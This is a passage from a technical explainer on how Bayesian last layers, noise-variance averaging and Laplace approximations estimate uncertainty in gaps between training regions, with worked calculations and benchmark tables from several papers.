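The runaway noise variance is the reason a penalty is needed. Thakur and colleagues also argue that the features grow without limit if there is no penalty, but the proof in Lorsung's thesis leaves out the effect on the determinant. Multiplying the features by $c>1$ and dividing the output weights by $c$ leaves the fit unchanged and makes the weights more probable under their prior, but this gain is bounded. Scaling $M$ features by a large $c$ also lowers $-\tfrac12\log|C|$ by about $M\log c$, so the full marginal likelihood eventually falls.

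#### A small noise variance shrinks V as well

A tiny $\sigma$ does more than remove the noise from the error bar. It also changes which combinations of features count as determined. With $\alpha = 1$, the posterior standard deviation of a combination's weight is:

| $\lambda$ (total squared size at the training points) | $\sigma = 0.03$ | $\sigma = 0.000045$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.95 | 0.0045 |
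| 100 | 0.003 | 0.0000045 |

The middle row is the problem case because the combination is nearly zero at the training points. The data barely constrain its weight when noise is moderate, but with almost no noise, even these small values determine the weight almost exactly. If the combination is large in the gap, most of the uncertainty there then disappears. Only a combination that is exactly zero at all training points avoids this problem, and learned features rarely cancel so perfectly.

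#### What the standard score implies

The value $\sigma = 0.000045$ comes from naval. A standard score of 8.58 implies an error bar of about that size, by the formula used earlier for the MAP networks. If the error bar in a gap were equally narrow, an error of 0.01 would cost

$$\frac{0.01^2}{2 \times 0.000045^2} \approx 25{,}000$$

nats. The RMSE is rounded, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 6,000 to 55,000. The measured −12,294.53 lies within that range, so the two-layer model may have added almost no width in the gaps where it failed. The large standard error suggests that two or three of the 14 splits account for most of the average.

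With one layer, the same calculation gives a loss of at least 3,000 nats, but the measured loss was 716, so either the error bars widened in some gaps or the noise variance was larger than on the standard splits.

The noise variance was probably too small on the energy dataset, where the two-layer model scored 0.10 on its training data and −0.69 on test data from the same regions. But on the naval dataset, the two scores were 8.68 and 8.58. The tiny error bar was almost exactly right wherever there were data, so ordinary overfitting can't be the main problem there. The mistake was to assume that the true function is an exact combination of 51 learned features everywhere, including in the gaps between training regions. An error of 0.01 is small for most purposes, but it is over 200 times the error bar.

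This also explains why a better fit can make the uncertainty estimates worse. The marginal likelihood depends on the features only through their values at the training inputs, so maximizing it favors features that fit precisely there and does not constrain them in the gap. Ober and Rasmussen avoided the catastrophic failures with a variant that also averages over the noise variance.

### Features trained to disagree

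If the usual objectives leave the features in the gap to chance, one can add a term that doesn't. Thakur and colleagues call their method LUNA, for "learned uncertainty-aware" features. It works as follows:

1. Attach several sets of output weights to the same hidden layers, so that the network produces several curves $f_1, \dots, f_K$ from shared features.
2. Train all the curves to fit the data, with weight decay, and add a penalty for having similar slopes:

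$$\lambda_{\text{div}} \sum_{i<j} \cos^2\big(\nabla f_i,\, \nabla f_j\big).$$

3. Discard the extra output weights, keep the features, and do Bayesian linear regression as before.

The penalty is lowest when the gradients of the curves are at right angles. Curves that pass through the same points with different slopes have to separate beyond those points, and the shared features must be rich enough to represent every curve. With a single input, the slope at each point is a single number, and two single numbers are always parallel, so each curve's slopes at many points have to be combined into one vector. To choose the settings, Thakur and colleagues keep the models in the top 10% for validation log likelihood and pick the one whose curves differ most.

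They did test gaps. On the cubic problem, LUNA's error bars resembled those of HMC and a Gaussian process. They also withheld the middle third along six inputs of three UCI datasets and measured how much higher the average function uncertainty was in the gap than at held-out points outside it:

| Input with the gap | MAP features | LUNA | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| yacht: Froude number | +24% ± 17 | +59% ± 37 | +72% ± 20 |
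| concrete: cement | −6% ± 4 | +56% ± 29 | +76% ± 15 |
| concrete: superplasticizer | +5% ± 6 | +416% ± 198 | +119% ± 20 |
| boston: rooms per dwelling | −7% ± 4 | −11% ± 5 | −16% ± 7 |
| boston: lower-status population | −6% ± 8 | +29% ± 18 | −2% ± 9 |
| boston: pupil–teacher ratio | −4% ± 6 | +61% ± 45 | +18% ± 13 |

Unlike the log likelihood, this measure depends only on the function uncertainty. The uncertainty was clearly higher in only one of the six gaps with MAP features, but it was higher in five with LUNA.

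A larger increase in uncertainty inside the gap isn't always better, though. For superplasticizer, LUNA's increase was more than three times that of the Gaussian process, but its RMSE in the gap was 10.13, against 8.47 with MAP features. The log likelihoods were −4.28 and −4.29 respectively, so LUNA's wider error bars roughly offset its worse predictions. For rooms per dwelling, all the methods were more certain inside the gap than outside it, perhaps because this split barely separated the test points from the training data. None of the six gaps came from the naval or energy datasets, so they don't show whether LUNA would prevent the collapses there.

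#### More inputs, and a gap in age

Lorsung's thesis adds a test in which the gap in the training data is a ball around the origin. The training points lie at distances between 1 and 2 from it, and the output is a point's distance from the origin plus a little noise. With one input, nearly every method, including the ordinary neural linear model, gave error bars like those of a Gaussian process. With two and three inputs, only LUNA stayed close to the Gaussian process. The neural linear model's uncertainty collapsed even where there were no data, so one-dimensional plots can be a poor guide to how a method behaves with more inputs.

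In the thesis, Lorsung also tested the features directly by training on the two outer intervals of a cubic with an added wiggle in the middle, then freezing the features and refitting only the output weights to data from inside the gap. LUNA's features gave a higher log likelihood than MAP features for every number of features tried, so they could represent more of the functions possible in the gap.

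In a last experiment, Lorsung trained a LUNA network to estimate actors' ages from photographs, using only people under 30 or over 40. Function uncertainty was 27% higher than on the training images for new faces aged between 30 and 40, and 2% higher for new faces from the training age groups. The gap in this task is in the output, age, and people of nearby ages look alike, so even a modest rise is encouraging.

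A related method in the thesis, TUNA, trains the extra curves to imitate functions drawn from a chosen Gaussian process. This lets the user specify how the function might behave in a gap. TUNA worked on the cubic problem but failed in the ball test with two and three inputs.

### Variational last layers

Maximising the marginal likelihood is awkward for large datasets, because it doesn't split into a sum over data points. Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, replace it with a lower bound that does. They give the output weights an adjustable Gaussian distribution $q$ with mean $\bar w$ and covariance $S$, and maximise

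$$\sum_{n=1}^N\left[\log\mathcal{N}\big(y_n;\, \bar w^\top\phi(x_n),\, \sigma^2\big) - \frac{\phi(x_n)^\top S\,\phi(x_n)}{2\sigma^2}\right] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\Vert\, p\big),$$

together with priors on the earlier weights and the noise. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far $q$ has moved from the prior $p$. Training can use small batches of data and needs no random sampling of weights.

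What does this change in a gap? For fixed features and noise, setting the derivative with respect to $S$ to zero gives

$$S^{-1} = \frac1\alpha I + \frac1{\sigma^2}\Phi^\top\Phi,$$

which is the exact posterior covariance from before. A fully optimised variational last layer therefore has the same in-between uncertainty as exact regression on the same features. Any improvement has to come from better features or a better noise variance.

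Harrison and colleagues acknowledge that training on the full marginal likelihood can make the posterior much too narrow, but report that the randomness of small-batch training prevents this in practice. Their main results cover accuracy, calibration, detection of unfamiliar inputs and contextual bandits, but don't separately measure the error bars in a gap between training regions. The gap splits of the Naval dataset would be a good test of the claim about small batches, because the damage there did not show up on ordinary test data.

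### Learned priors for the last layer

*Last Layer Empirical Bayes* (Villecroze, Wang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2025) changes the prior instead of the posterior. Ensembles usually give better uncertainty estimates than Bayesian networks with a fixed, vague prior, and one can interpret an ensemble as a Bayesian model whose prior was learned from the data. The method is meant to get the same benefit from one network. It represents the distribution of the last layer's weights with a *normalising flow*, an invertible network that turns simple random numbers into samples from a complicated distribution. Training maximises the average log likelihood of the data over these samples.

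The method was tested only on image classification, with no gap between training regions. It performed about as well as other methods that need similar amounts of computation, but not as well as an ensemble. In regression with a gap, changing some combination of output weights may have no effect at the training points. Every distribution for that combination then has the same average log likelihood, so the objective can't determine the width of the error bar in the gap. The flow's starting point and limited flexibility would determine it instead, whereas a fixed prior at least makes that choice explicit.

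### Is uncertainty about the features missing?

The common objection to all these methods is that they treat the features as known. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists this as a basic limitation, and *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* says that variational last layers can't forecast uncertainty properly where data are sparse.

One could keep all the trained weights fixed and attach uncertainty to the activations instead. If the features at $x$ have an error with covariance $A(x)$, independent of the output weights, the function variance becomes

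$$\phi^\top V\phi + \bar w^\top A\,\bar w + \operatorname{tr}(VA).$$

The last two terms widen the error bar in a gap only if $A(x)$ is larger there, and the training outputs contain no direct evidence of how large it should be.

Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, account for uncertainty in the earlier weights using the network's gradients, which describe how a small change in any weight would change the output. Their method compresses this information into the space of the last-layer features to keep computation low. They prove that the resulting variance is never smaller than that of an ordinary Bayesian last layer and report better calibration on UCI regression and other tasks.

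However, a larger variance doesn't by itself provide in-between uncertainty. Raising $\alpha$ also increases the function variance at every input, but it can't create a peak in a gap that the features cross in a straight line. The proof doesn't show whether the new method's variance rises more in the gap than at the data.

*Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* argues that treating only the last layer as Bayesian misses nothing important. It compares this method with a model that is linear in all the weights near their trained values. The last-layer method had the better average log likelihood on seven of nine UCI datasets, though most differences were within the error bars. On a language task, it took about a tenth of the time and less than a third of the memory of the other model. The paper concludes that function uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features,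 not from the features themselves.

This is convincing for predictions near the data, and the savings are large. But the UCI comparison gives one score per dataset, with no separate score for gaps. If Ober and Rasmussen had reported only the standard splits, their regularised models would also have looked excellent on the naval dataset.

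## Averaging over the noise variance

The regularised model collapsed on the naval dataset with an extremely small noise variance, so an obvious remedy is to treat the noise variance as unknown too and average over it. Ober and Rasmussen did this in their *Bayesian noise* model, another version of the Bayesian last layer. It had no catastrophic failures on the gap splits, but averaging over the noise variance can't explain why its error bars were wider there.

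### A joint prior for the weights and the noise

The model keeps the learned features $\phi(x)$ and places a *normal-inverse-gamma* prior on the output weights and the noise variance together:

$$\sigma^2 \sim \Gamma^{-1}(a_0, b_0), \qquad w \mid \sigma^2 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, \sigma^2\alpha I).$$

The inverse-gamma distribution covers positive numbers. Its two parameters work like imaginary earlier data: $2a_0$ observations with a total squared error of $2b_0$. The prior variance of the weights is now $\sigma^2\alpha$ instead of $\alpha$, which keeps the posterior in closed form. The posterior is again normal-inverse-gamma, with

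$$V^{-1} = \frac1\alpha I + \Phi^\top\Phi, \qquad \bar w = V\Phi^\top Y,$$

$$a = a_0 + \frac N2, \qquad b = b_0 + \tfrac12\big(Y^\top Y - \bar w^\top V^{-1}\bar w\big).$$

So $a$ grows with the number of data points. The bracketed term in $b$ equals $\lVert Y - \Phi\bar w\rVert^2 + \lVert\bar w\rVert^2/\alpha$, the squared error on the training data plus a penalty for large weights. Unlike the covariance in the previous section, this $V$ doesn't contain $\sigma^2$.

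Averaging over both unknowns gives a Student-t distribution for a new output. It looks like a Gaussian with heavier tails, and the tails get thinner as its *degrees of freedom* increase. Here it has $2a = 2a_0 + N$ degrees of freedom, centre $\bar w^\top\phi(x_*)$ and squared scale

$$\frac ba\big(1 + \phi(x_*)^\top V\phi(x_*)\big).$$

### Only the weight term grows in a gap

When $a > 1$, the variance of this prediction is

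$$\underbrace{\frac{b}{a-1}}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\frac{b}{a-1}\,\phi(x_*)^\top V\phi(x_*)}_{\text{function}}.$$

The input $x_*$ appears only in the function term, which disappears if the function is known and only the noise variance is uncertain. *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks* (2019) derives the distribution for this case, a Student-t centred on the known mean with squared scale $b/a$. If $a$ and $b$ are the same at every input, the error bar has the same width everywhere.

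In the cubic problem, for example, take $a_0 = b_0 = 1$ and suppose that the 100 training errors have a mean square of 9. If the function is known, $a = 51$ and $b = 451$, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{451/50} = 3.0$ both at the data and in the middle of the gap. If the output weights are uncertain and $\phi^\top V\phi = 16/9$ at $x = 0$, the uncertainty in the weights alone raises the standard deviation there from 3.0 to 5.0.

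The noise and function terms share the factor $b/(a-1)$, so the ratio of the error bar's width in a gap to its width at the data depends only on the features, the training inputs and $\alpha$. If the noise estimate is ten times too small, the function uncertainty is also ten times too small.

### Heavy tails can't explain the gain

A Student-t distribution penalises large errors less than a Gaussian does, which might seem to explain the better gap scores. But with this much training data the two distributions are nearly the same. A gap split of energy trains on 512 buildings, and one of naval on about 7,956 points. With $a_0 = 1$, the penalties in nats compared with a perfect prediction are:

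| Error ÷ error bar | Gaussian | Student-t, 514 degrees of freedom (energy) | Student-t, 7,958 degrees of freedom (naval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 46 | 50 |
| 39 | 760 | 354 | 696 |
| 220 | 24,200 | 1,173 | 7,790 |

The Student-t's heavier tails matter only for extremely large errors, and even then the penalty remains huge. In the two-layer regularised model, a typical error in the gap of the naval dataset was over 200 times the error bar at the data. A Student-t with the same scale would still have scored thousands of nats below zero, whereas the Bayesian noise models scored between −1.17 and −5.84.

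### Scores in the gaps

Ober and Rasmussen trained two versions. In the *fitted-prior* version, the marginal likelihood sets $a_0$, $b_0$ and the prior variances $\alpha$ of the weights and bias at the same time as the earlier weights. In the *tuned-prior* version, these parameters stay fixed while the network trains, and Bayesian optimisation searches for the values with the best validation score. These are the average test log likelihoods on four of the gap datasets:

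| Model | Hidden layers | naval | energy | concrete | power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 1 | −12.06 ± 4.98 | −4.06 ± 1.27 | −3.61 ± 0.03 | −2.87 ± 0.03 |
| MAP | 2 | −61.22 ± 28.17 | −6.55 ± 2.39 | −3.60 ± 0.06 | −2.89 ± 0.04 |
| Bayesian noise, fitted prior | 1 | −4.30 ± 1.32 | −3.67 ± 1.11 | −3.74 ± 0.13 | −2.93 ± 0.04 |
| Bayesian noise, fitted prior | 2 | −5.84 ± 1.40 | −4.22 ± 1.26 | −3.66 ± 0.13 | −3.16 ± 0.08 |
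| Bayesian noise, tuned prior | 1 | −1.17 ± 0.80 | −3.78 ± 1.16 | −3.72 ± 0.06 | −2.96 ± 0.05 |
| Bayesian noise, tuned prior | 2 | −2.29 ± 0.99 | −3.87 ± 1.20 | −4.22 ± 0.17 | −3.13 ± 0.09 |

The only clear improvement was on the naval dataset. On energy, all four Bayesian noise models scored within one standard error of the tuned one-layer MAP network, which has no in-between uncertainty. Their prediction errors there were larger (an RMSE of 4.76 for the one-layer tuned-prior model, against 2.83 for MAP), so their error bars were probably wider. On concrete and power, several of them did worse than MAP. The two-layer tuned-prior model had the lowest score on concrete, with an RMSE of 9.20 against 7.79 for one-layer MAP.

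In Ober and Rasmussen's results on the gap splits, the one-layer tuned-prior model did better than the two-layer one on at least six of the nine datasets, including naval and energy. This contradicts their claim that the two-layer model had "by far the best performance" on those splits. Their appendix also notes that the Bayesian noise models got worse in the gaps as layers were added.

#### How much wider the error bars became on naval

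Part of the gain on naval comes from better predictions, since the RMSE in the gaps was 0.01 for the Bayesian noise models and 0.02 for one-layer MAP. But the error bars must have widened too. The one-layer tuned-prior model scored 7.36 on naval's standard splits, which implies an error bar of about 0.00015 where there are data. To score −1.17 in the gaps, where its errors were 0.01, it needed an error bar of about 0.003.

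That is roughly 19 times as wide, though the factor could be anywhere from 9 to 29 because the RMSE is rounded. This rough calculation treats all the gaps alike and takes the noise from the standard splits. Still, a constant error bar could not have produced both scores, because at ±0.003 the model would have scored only about 5 on the standard splits.

This is real in-between uncertainty, but there is too little of it. An error of 0.01 is still about three and a half times the error bar. If the error bar had been the right width, the gap score would have been around 3.2.

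### Why the model didn't collapse

The regularised model also averages over the noise variance, but only after it has learned its features. For the two-layer version, this made no statistically significant difference to the gap scores. Averaging after training didn't prevent the collapse, so any benefit must come from how the Bayesian noise model trains its features. The explanation that follows is inferred, because no experiment isolates the cause.

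#### A floor under the noise

The Bayesian noise model trains its features by maximising

$$\log p(Y \mid X) = -\tfrac12\log|I + \alpha\Phi\Phi^\top| + a_0\log b_0 - a\log b + \text{const},$$

where the constant depends only on $a_0$ and $N$. If the prior parameters stay fixed, $b$ can't fall below $b_0$. Once the training errors are small compared with $b_0$, fitting them even more closely gains almost nothing. The regularised model has no such floor.

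This floor holds only in the tuned-prior version. If $b_0$ and $\alpha$ are also fitted to the data, $b_0$ can shrink to zero while $\alpha$ grows. With features that fit the outputs exactly, the objective grows like $\tfrac12(N - M)\log\alpha$, so it has no maximum, as in the regularised model. Ober and Rasmussen stopped training early, based on the validation score, which may have prevented this.

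The naval scores also suggest that the floor explains only a small part of the gain. Compared with the regularised models, the tuned-prior models' standard scores imply error bars that are only about twice as wide at the data. Doubling an error bar cuts the penalty for a given error to a quarter, which would still leave the two-layer model at around −3,000. The two-layer fitted-prior model is even more telling:

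| Two-layer model on naval | Standard splits | Gap splits | RMSE in gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised | 8.58 ± 0.03 | −12,294.53 ± 7,478.34 | 0.01 |
| Bayesian noise, fitted prior | 8.61 ± 0.06 | −5.84 ± 1.40 | 0.01 |

The two models have almost the same error bar at the data and similar errors in the gaps. So unless the noise estimates differed greatly on the gap splits, only much greater function uncertainty can explain the second score.

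#### A weight prior that scales with the noise

The factor $\sigma^2$ in the weight prior can't add function uncertainty by itself, because for any given noise variance, a prior variance of $\sigma^2\alpha$ is the same as an ordinary prior variance of that size. But if $\alpha$ stays fixed during training, a tiny $\sigma^2$ makes output weights of ordinary size very improbable. This makes the noise variance less likely to collapse toward zero when the data are nearly noiseless, as in the naval dataset.

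With noisy data, the same prior can do the opposite. Moran, Ročková and George (2018) show in *Variance prior forms for high-dimensional Bayesian variable selection* that it acts like one extra observation of the noise for every weight. If most weights are close to zero, these extra observations pull the noise estimate towards zero. The researchers simulated 100 data points with 90 candidate inputs, only six of which affected the output. The true noise variance was 3, but the median estimate with the scaled prior was 0.27. With independent priors on the weights and the noise, the estimates were centred near the true value, and the researchers therefore recommend them.

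This bias should be small in Ober and Rasmussen's experiments, where 51 output weights are fitted to hundreds or thousands of data points. On a gap split of the energy dataset, it would lower the noise variance by about a tenth at most. A more serious problem is that $a = a_0 + N/2$ does not account for the weights in earlier layers, which were fitted to the same data. For energy, a network with two hidden layers has 3,000 of these weights and 512 training points.

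#### The missing penalty on the earlier weights

Besides treating the noise differently, the regularised model has an $L_2$ penalty on its earlier weights that the Bayesian noise models lack. Thakur and colleagues argued that weight decay can remove features that vary only in the gap. Leaving out the penalty may therefore have preserved the features needed for function uncertainty. This would fit the naval scores better than a change in the noise estimate would.

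The two models also differed in the starting prior variance of their output weights, which was 1/50 in the regularised model and 1 in the fitted-prior model, and in the procedures for setting the prior and stopping training. A clean test would keep all of this the same and change only whether the model averages over the noise variance while it learns its features.

### Ranks on the standard splits

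Ober and Rasmussen also ranked all ten models by test log likelihood on each standard split, where 1 is the best:

| Average rank | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| MAP | 8.28 | 6.87 |
| Bayesian last layer on MAP features | 6.27 | 5.53 |
| Regularised marginal likelihood | 5.57 | 4.55 |
| Bayesian noise, fitted prior | 5.41 | 3.71 |
| Bayesian noise, tuned prior | 5.52 | 3.29 |

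The two-layer Bayesian noise models ranked highest, with no statistically significant difference between them. The one-layer versions ranked about the same as the regularised model, so the second layer mattered more than the treatment of the noise. Ranks don't show the size of a difference, and Ober and Rasmussen didn't calculate ranks for the gap splits.

### Without tuning

The tuned scores required a lot of computation. For each model, Bayesian optimisation tried 10 random settings and then 50 more, and the fitted-prior version needed a search over ten learning rates. For the untuned runs of the Bayesian noise models, Ober and Rasmussen set $a_0$, $b_0$ and the prior variances to 1 and trained for 5,000 passes through the data. Training could then adjust these values in the fitted-prior version, but they stayed fixed in the other.

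On the gap splits, the Bayesian noise models were much more stable than the rest:

| Two-layer model, no tuning | naval, gap | energy, gap | wine, gap | wine, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | −511.37 | −1,018.49 | −6.46 | −2.36 |
| Regularised | −365.79 | −618.22 | −305.93 | −194.96 |
| Bayesian noise, fitted prior | −3.51 | −6.62 | −5.43 | −13.20 |
| Bayesian noise, prior fixed at 1 | −1.09 | −3.81 | −5.19 | −12.49 |

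The lowest gap score of any two-layer Bayesian noise model was −8.74, on the yacht dataset. On the naval dataset, both two-layer versions did slightly better without tuning, which isn't very surprising because the validation data came from outside the gap.

Wine is the dataset where this approach failed. With tuning, every Bayesian noise model scored about −0.97 on its standard splits, but without tuning the two-layer models fell to −13.20 and −12.49. Their RMSE rose from 0.63 to about 0.9, and their typical error was about five times their error bar, even though the test wines came from the same regions as the training wines. The networks had 3,150 earlier weights and only about 1,440 training wines, so they probably fitted much of the noise. Averaging over $\sigma^2$ can't correct for noise that the features have already fitted. The one-layer models, with 600 earlier weights, scored much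 better, at −1.34 and −1.48.

Both two-layer models scored higher on wine's gap splits than on its standard splits, despite slightly larger prediction errors. So their error bars must have been wider in the gaps, though still much too narrow. Function uncertainty may have widened them, but a larger noise estimate would have had the same effect.

The Bayesian noise model reduces the risk of very poor predictions in gaps between training regions, but it still needs tuning to work well on ordinary data.

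### Separating noise from function uncertainty

Later work has tried to estimate the two kinds of uncertainty more reliably. Wang, Kawasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Multivariate Bayesian Last Layer for Regression with Uncertainty Quantification and Decomposition*, extend the normal-inverse-gamma model to several outputs and to noise that varies with the input. They also prove that if both the mean and the covariance of the prior on the output weights are chosen by maximizing the marginal likelihood, the best covariance is zero and all function uncertainty disappears, whether or not the noise variance is known.

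When the prior mean equals the weights that fit the data best, any spread around it lowers the probability of the data. Ober and Rasmussen avoided this problem by keeping the prior mean at zero, but someone who adds a Bayesian last layer to a trained network could easily run into it by using the trained output weights as the prior mean. Wang and colleagues recommend fixing the mean at zero or adding a further prior that prevents the covariance from shrinking to zero.

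Wang and colleagues also tested a network with a variance output for the noise and a Bayesian last layer for the function on 500 points from four separate intervals. Its error bars widened moderately between the intervals, mostly because of the noise estimate. Function uncertainty became large only far outside the data. Other training runs gave erratic results, some with too much noise and too little function uncertainty in the gaps. They attribute this to the learned features, which were highly redundant.

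Yi and Bessa separate the two estimates by training them in turn:

1. Train an ordinary network to predict the mean.
2. Keep the mean fixed and train a second network on the squared errors, to estimate the noise variance at each input.
3. Keep the noise variance fixed and train a Bayesian neural network, which gives a new mean and the function uncertainty.

They can then repeat the last two steps, and one repeat is usually enough. In simulations of deforming materials, where they knew the true noise, methods that learned everything together overestimated both the noise and the function uncertainty. Training the parts one at a time reduced both errors.

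The benefit in gaps is less certain. On chair images with a gap in the angles, training in turn scored better than joint training when the Bayesian network was an ensemble (−5.36 against −5.86), but worse when it used a sampling method (−6.02 against −3.45). On chairs without a gap, the jointly trained sampler scored only −2.84, compared with −0.14 for training in turn, so its better gap score probably came from error bars that were too wide everywhere.

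Wizgall and colleagues measured how closely estimates of noise and function uncertainty move together across inputs. In their generated data, the true noise and the variance of the reference posterior had an average rank correlation of 0.42. The worst result came from a boosting method that uses a normal-inverse-gamma distribution, whose two estimates had a correlation of 1.00. Its function uncertainty ranked the inputs in practically the same order as its noise estimate, so it gave almost no separate information about where data were missing.

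The shared factor is a plausible cause of the excess correlation. If a method predicts a separate normal-inverse-gamma distribution for each input, its noise and function variances rise and fall together unless something else changes the ratio between them. In Ober and Rasmussen's model, the noise is constant and $\phi^\top V\phi$ changes that ratio. However, Wizgall and colleagues found that the methods with the least excess correlation did not necessarily come closest to the true uncertainties.

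## Laplace approximation around the fitted network

The Laplace approximation places one Gaussian over all the network's weights, centred on their trained values, whereas a Bayesian last layer treats the earlier weights as known. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where a small change to the weights makes the fit much worse, and wide where it barely affects the fit.

### From trained weights to error bars

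The method adds three steps to ordinary training:

1. Train the network to its MAP estimate $\hat w$ and fit the noise variance $\sigma^2$.
2. At each training input, compute the gradient $g(x) = \nabla_w f(x; w)$ at $\hat w$. Each entry gives the change in the output at $x$ per small change in one weight.
3. Build the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from these gradients and the prior variance $\alpha$:

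$$\Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{n=1}^N g(x_n)\,g(x_n)^\top + \frac1\alpha I.$$

4. Predict with

$$\mathcal{N}\big(y_*;\; f(x_*; \hat w),\; \sigma^2 + g(x_*)^\top \Sigma\, g(x_*)\big).$$

These are the formulas for the Bayesian last layer with $g(x)$ in place of the features $\phi(x)$. The gradient with respect to the output weights is $\phi(x)$, so $g(x)$ contains all the last-layer features plus an entry for every earlier weight. With one input and 50 hidden units, $g(x)$ has 151 entries and $\phi(x)$ has 51. For the same network, $\sigma^2$ and $\alpha$, the error bar is at least as wide as that of a Bayesian last layer.

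The matrix in step 3 is the *Gauss-Newton* approximation to the curvature of the log posterior. The exact curvature has one more term,

$$-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_n \big(y_n - f(x_n; \hat w)\big)\,\nabla_w^2 f(x_n; \hat w),$$

which is expensive to compute and can leave a matrix that has no valid covariance as its inverse. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, point out two conditions that make this term vanish. One is a perfect fit to every training output, which would usually mean overfitting. The other is a network that is linear in its weights. They therefore read the Gauss-Newton step as a change of model, from the real network to

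$$f_{\text{lin}}(x; w) = f(x; \hat w) + g(x)^\top (w - \hat w).$$

With Gaussian noise, $\Sigma$ is the exact posterior covariance of this linearised model. The model's posterior mean is $\hat w$ only if training reached the minimum, which it often doesn't. Tailor and colleagues describe a correction called *refinement*, which solves a single least-squares problem to find the best weights for the linearised model.

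### Two weights that move together

The earlier network with a single hidden unit, $f(x) = w\max(0, x-k)$, illustrates the effect of the covariances. The data are at (−1, 0) and (1, 1), and the noise standard deviation is 0.1. Both weights have a prior variance of 1, with prior means of 0 for $w$ and 1 for $k$. The MAP estimate is then almost exactly $w = 1$ and $k = 0$.

To the right of the kink, the output's gradient with respect to $(w, k)$ is $(x, -1)$. At $x = 1$ this is $(1, -1)$, so raising the slope and moving the kink right by the same amount leaves the output unchanged. The data don't constrain that combination, so it keeps its full prior variance. At $x = 0.5$ the gradient is $(0.5, -1)$, so the two changes no longer cancel and the output varies.

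In $\Sigma$, both weights have a variance of about 0.5 and their correlation is 0.99. The last column of this table shows what happens if one keeps only the diagonal of $\Sigma^{-1}$, which treats the weights as independent:

| $x$ | Standard deviation of $f$, full $\Sigma$ | Standard deviation of $f$, diagonal only |
|---|---|---|
| just left of 0 | 0 | 0 |
| just right of 0 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
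| 1 (data) | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.22 |

The diagonal version gives lower uncertainty in the gap than at the data point. It uses only how well each weight is determined when the other is held fixed, and by that measure both weights look well determined.

#### Jumps at the kinks

With the full matrix, the standard deviation jumps from 0 to 0.71 at the kink. The derivative of the output with respect to the kink's position is zero on the left and $-w$ on the right, so $g(x)$ is discontinuous although $f(x)$ is continuous. Foong and colleagues saw such jumps in a plot for a network with 50 ReLUs and therefore used only tanh units in their main Laplace tests.

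The jumps come from the approximation. In the exact posterior, each plausible network has the kink in a different place, so the average over them changes smoothly. A Bayesian last layer doesn't produce jumps either, because $\phi(x)$ is continuous. Tailor and colleagues used GeLUs, a smooth variant of ReLUs.

### Sampling the weights or linearising the network

Step 4 uses the linearised network, so the full method is called *linearised Laplace*. The alternative, *sampled Laplace*, draws sets of weights from the same Gaussian and runs each through the real network. It usually works much worse, even though it avoids the extra approximation of linearising.

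In the single-unit network, take a step of size $t$ in the unconstrained direction, to $w = 1 + t$ and $k = t$. The linearised output at $x = 1$ stays at 1. The real network outputs

$$(1+t)(1-t) = 1 - t^2.$$

A typical step is 0.7, which lowers the output to about 0.5, five noise standard deviations below the data. The real network's prediction, averaged over the Gaussian, is about 0.57 at a point where the observed value is 1. The weights that fit the data lie on the curve $w = 1/(1-k)$, and the Gaussian is stretched along a straight line that touches this curve only at the MAP estimate.

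Dropping the extra curvature term makes this worse. The MAP network misses the data point by 0.01, but dividing that by $\sigma^2 = 0.01$ gives 1, as large as the prior's contribution to the curvature in the unconstrained direction. Keeping the term would halve the variance in that direction. The Gauss-Newton Gaussian is therefore the right width for the linearised network but too wide for the real one. Linearising still doesn't recover the exact answer, since exact averaging over the real network gives a standard deviation of about 0.2 at $x = 0.5$, compared with 0.36 in the table.

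Immer and colleagues show a similar mismatch in a classifier with two weights, $5\tanh(wx + b)$. The exact posterior for the slope $w$ is skewed and contains only positive values. The symmetric Gaussian also covers negative slopes, so some sampled networks swap the two classes. In larger networks, sampling from the Gaussian can severely reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, a trained network classified 80.9% of images correctly. Sampling from the Gaussian cut this to 21.7%, while linearising the network and using the same Gaussian gave 81.4%.

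An older remedy, *damping*, shrinks the Gaussian so that samples stay closer to the trained weights. It brought the accuracy of sampling back to 80.8%. In regression, a smaller Gaussian would presumably also reduce the uncertainty in the gap between training regions.

### Scores on the standard and gap splits

Foong and colleagues first tried linearised Laplace on their noisy sine wave. Its error bars widened between the two stretches of data, as HMC's did. Sampled Laplace fitted so badly that its error bars would have filled the whole plot, so the researchers left it out.

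They then ran both versions on the UCI datasets. These are the average test log likelihoods on the two datasets where MAP failed, all with tanh units:

| Method | Hidden layers | Naval, standard | Naval, gap | Energy, standard | Energy, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 1 | 5.48 ± 0.05 | −260.25 ± 47.20 | −1.12 ± 0.05 | −104.53 ± 61.60 |
| Linearised Laplace | 1 | 6.40 ± 0.06 | −15.66 ± 4.26 | −0.82 ± 0.03 | −6.49 ± 2.81 |
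| Sampled Laplace | 1 | 3.19 ± 0.05 | 2.20 ± 0.14 | −2.77 ± 0.02 | −14.08 ± 7.03 |
| MAP | 2 | 5.72 ± 0.10 | −219.61 ± 40.19 | −0.86 ± 0.02 | −113.12 ± 66.11 |
| Linearised Laplace | 2 | 6.29 ± 0.19 | −20.76 ± 6.05 | −0.65 ± 0.05 | −6.34 ± 3.49 |
| Sampled Laplace | 2 | 3.80 ± 0.02 | −51.99 ± 13.75 | −2.67 ± 0.02 | −17.17 ± 8.88 |

Linearised Laplace cut MAP's loss in the gaps by more than 90% and also scored better than MAP on the standard splits. Foong and colleagues conclude that no other method they tested did well on the standard splits without a catastrophic result on the gap splits.

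#### How good is −15.66?

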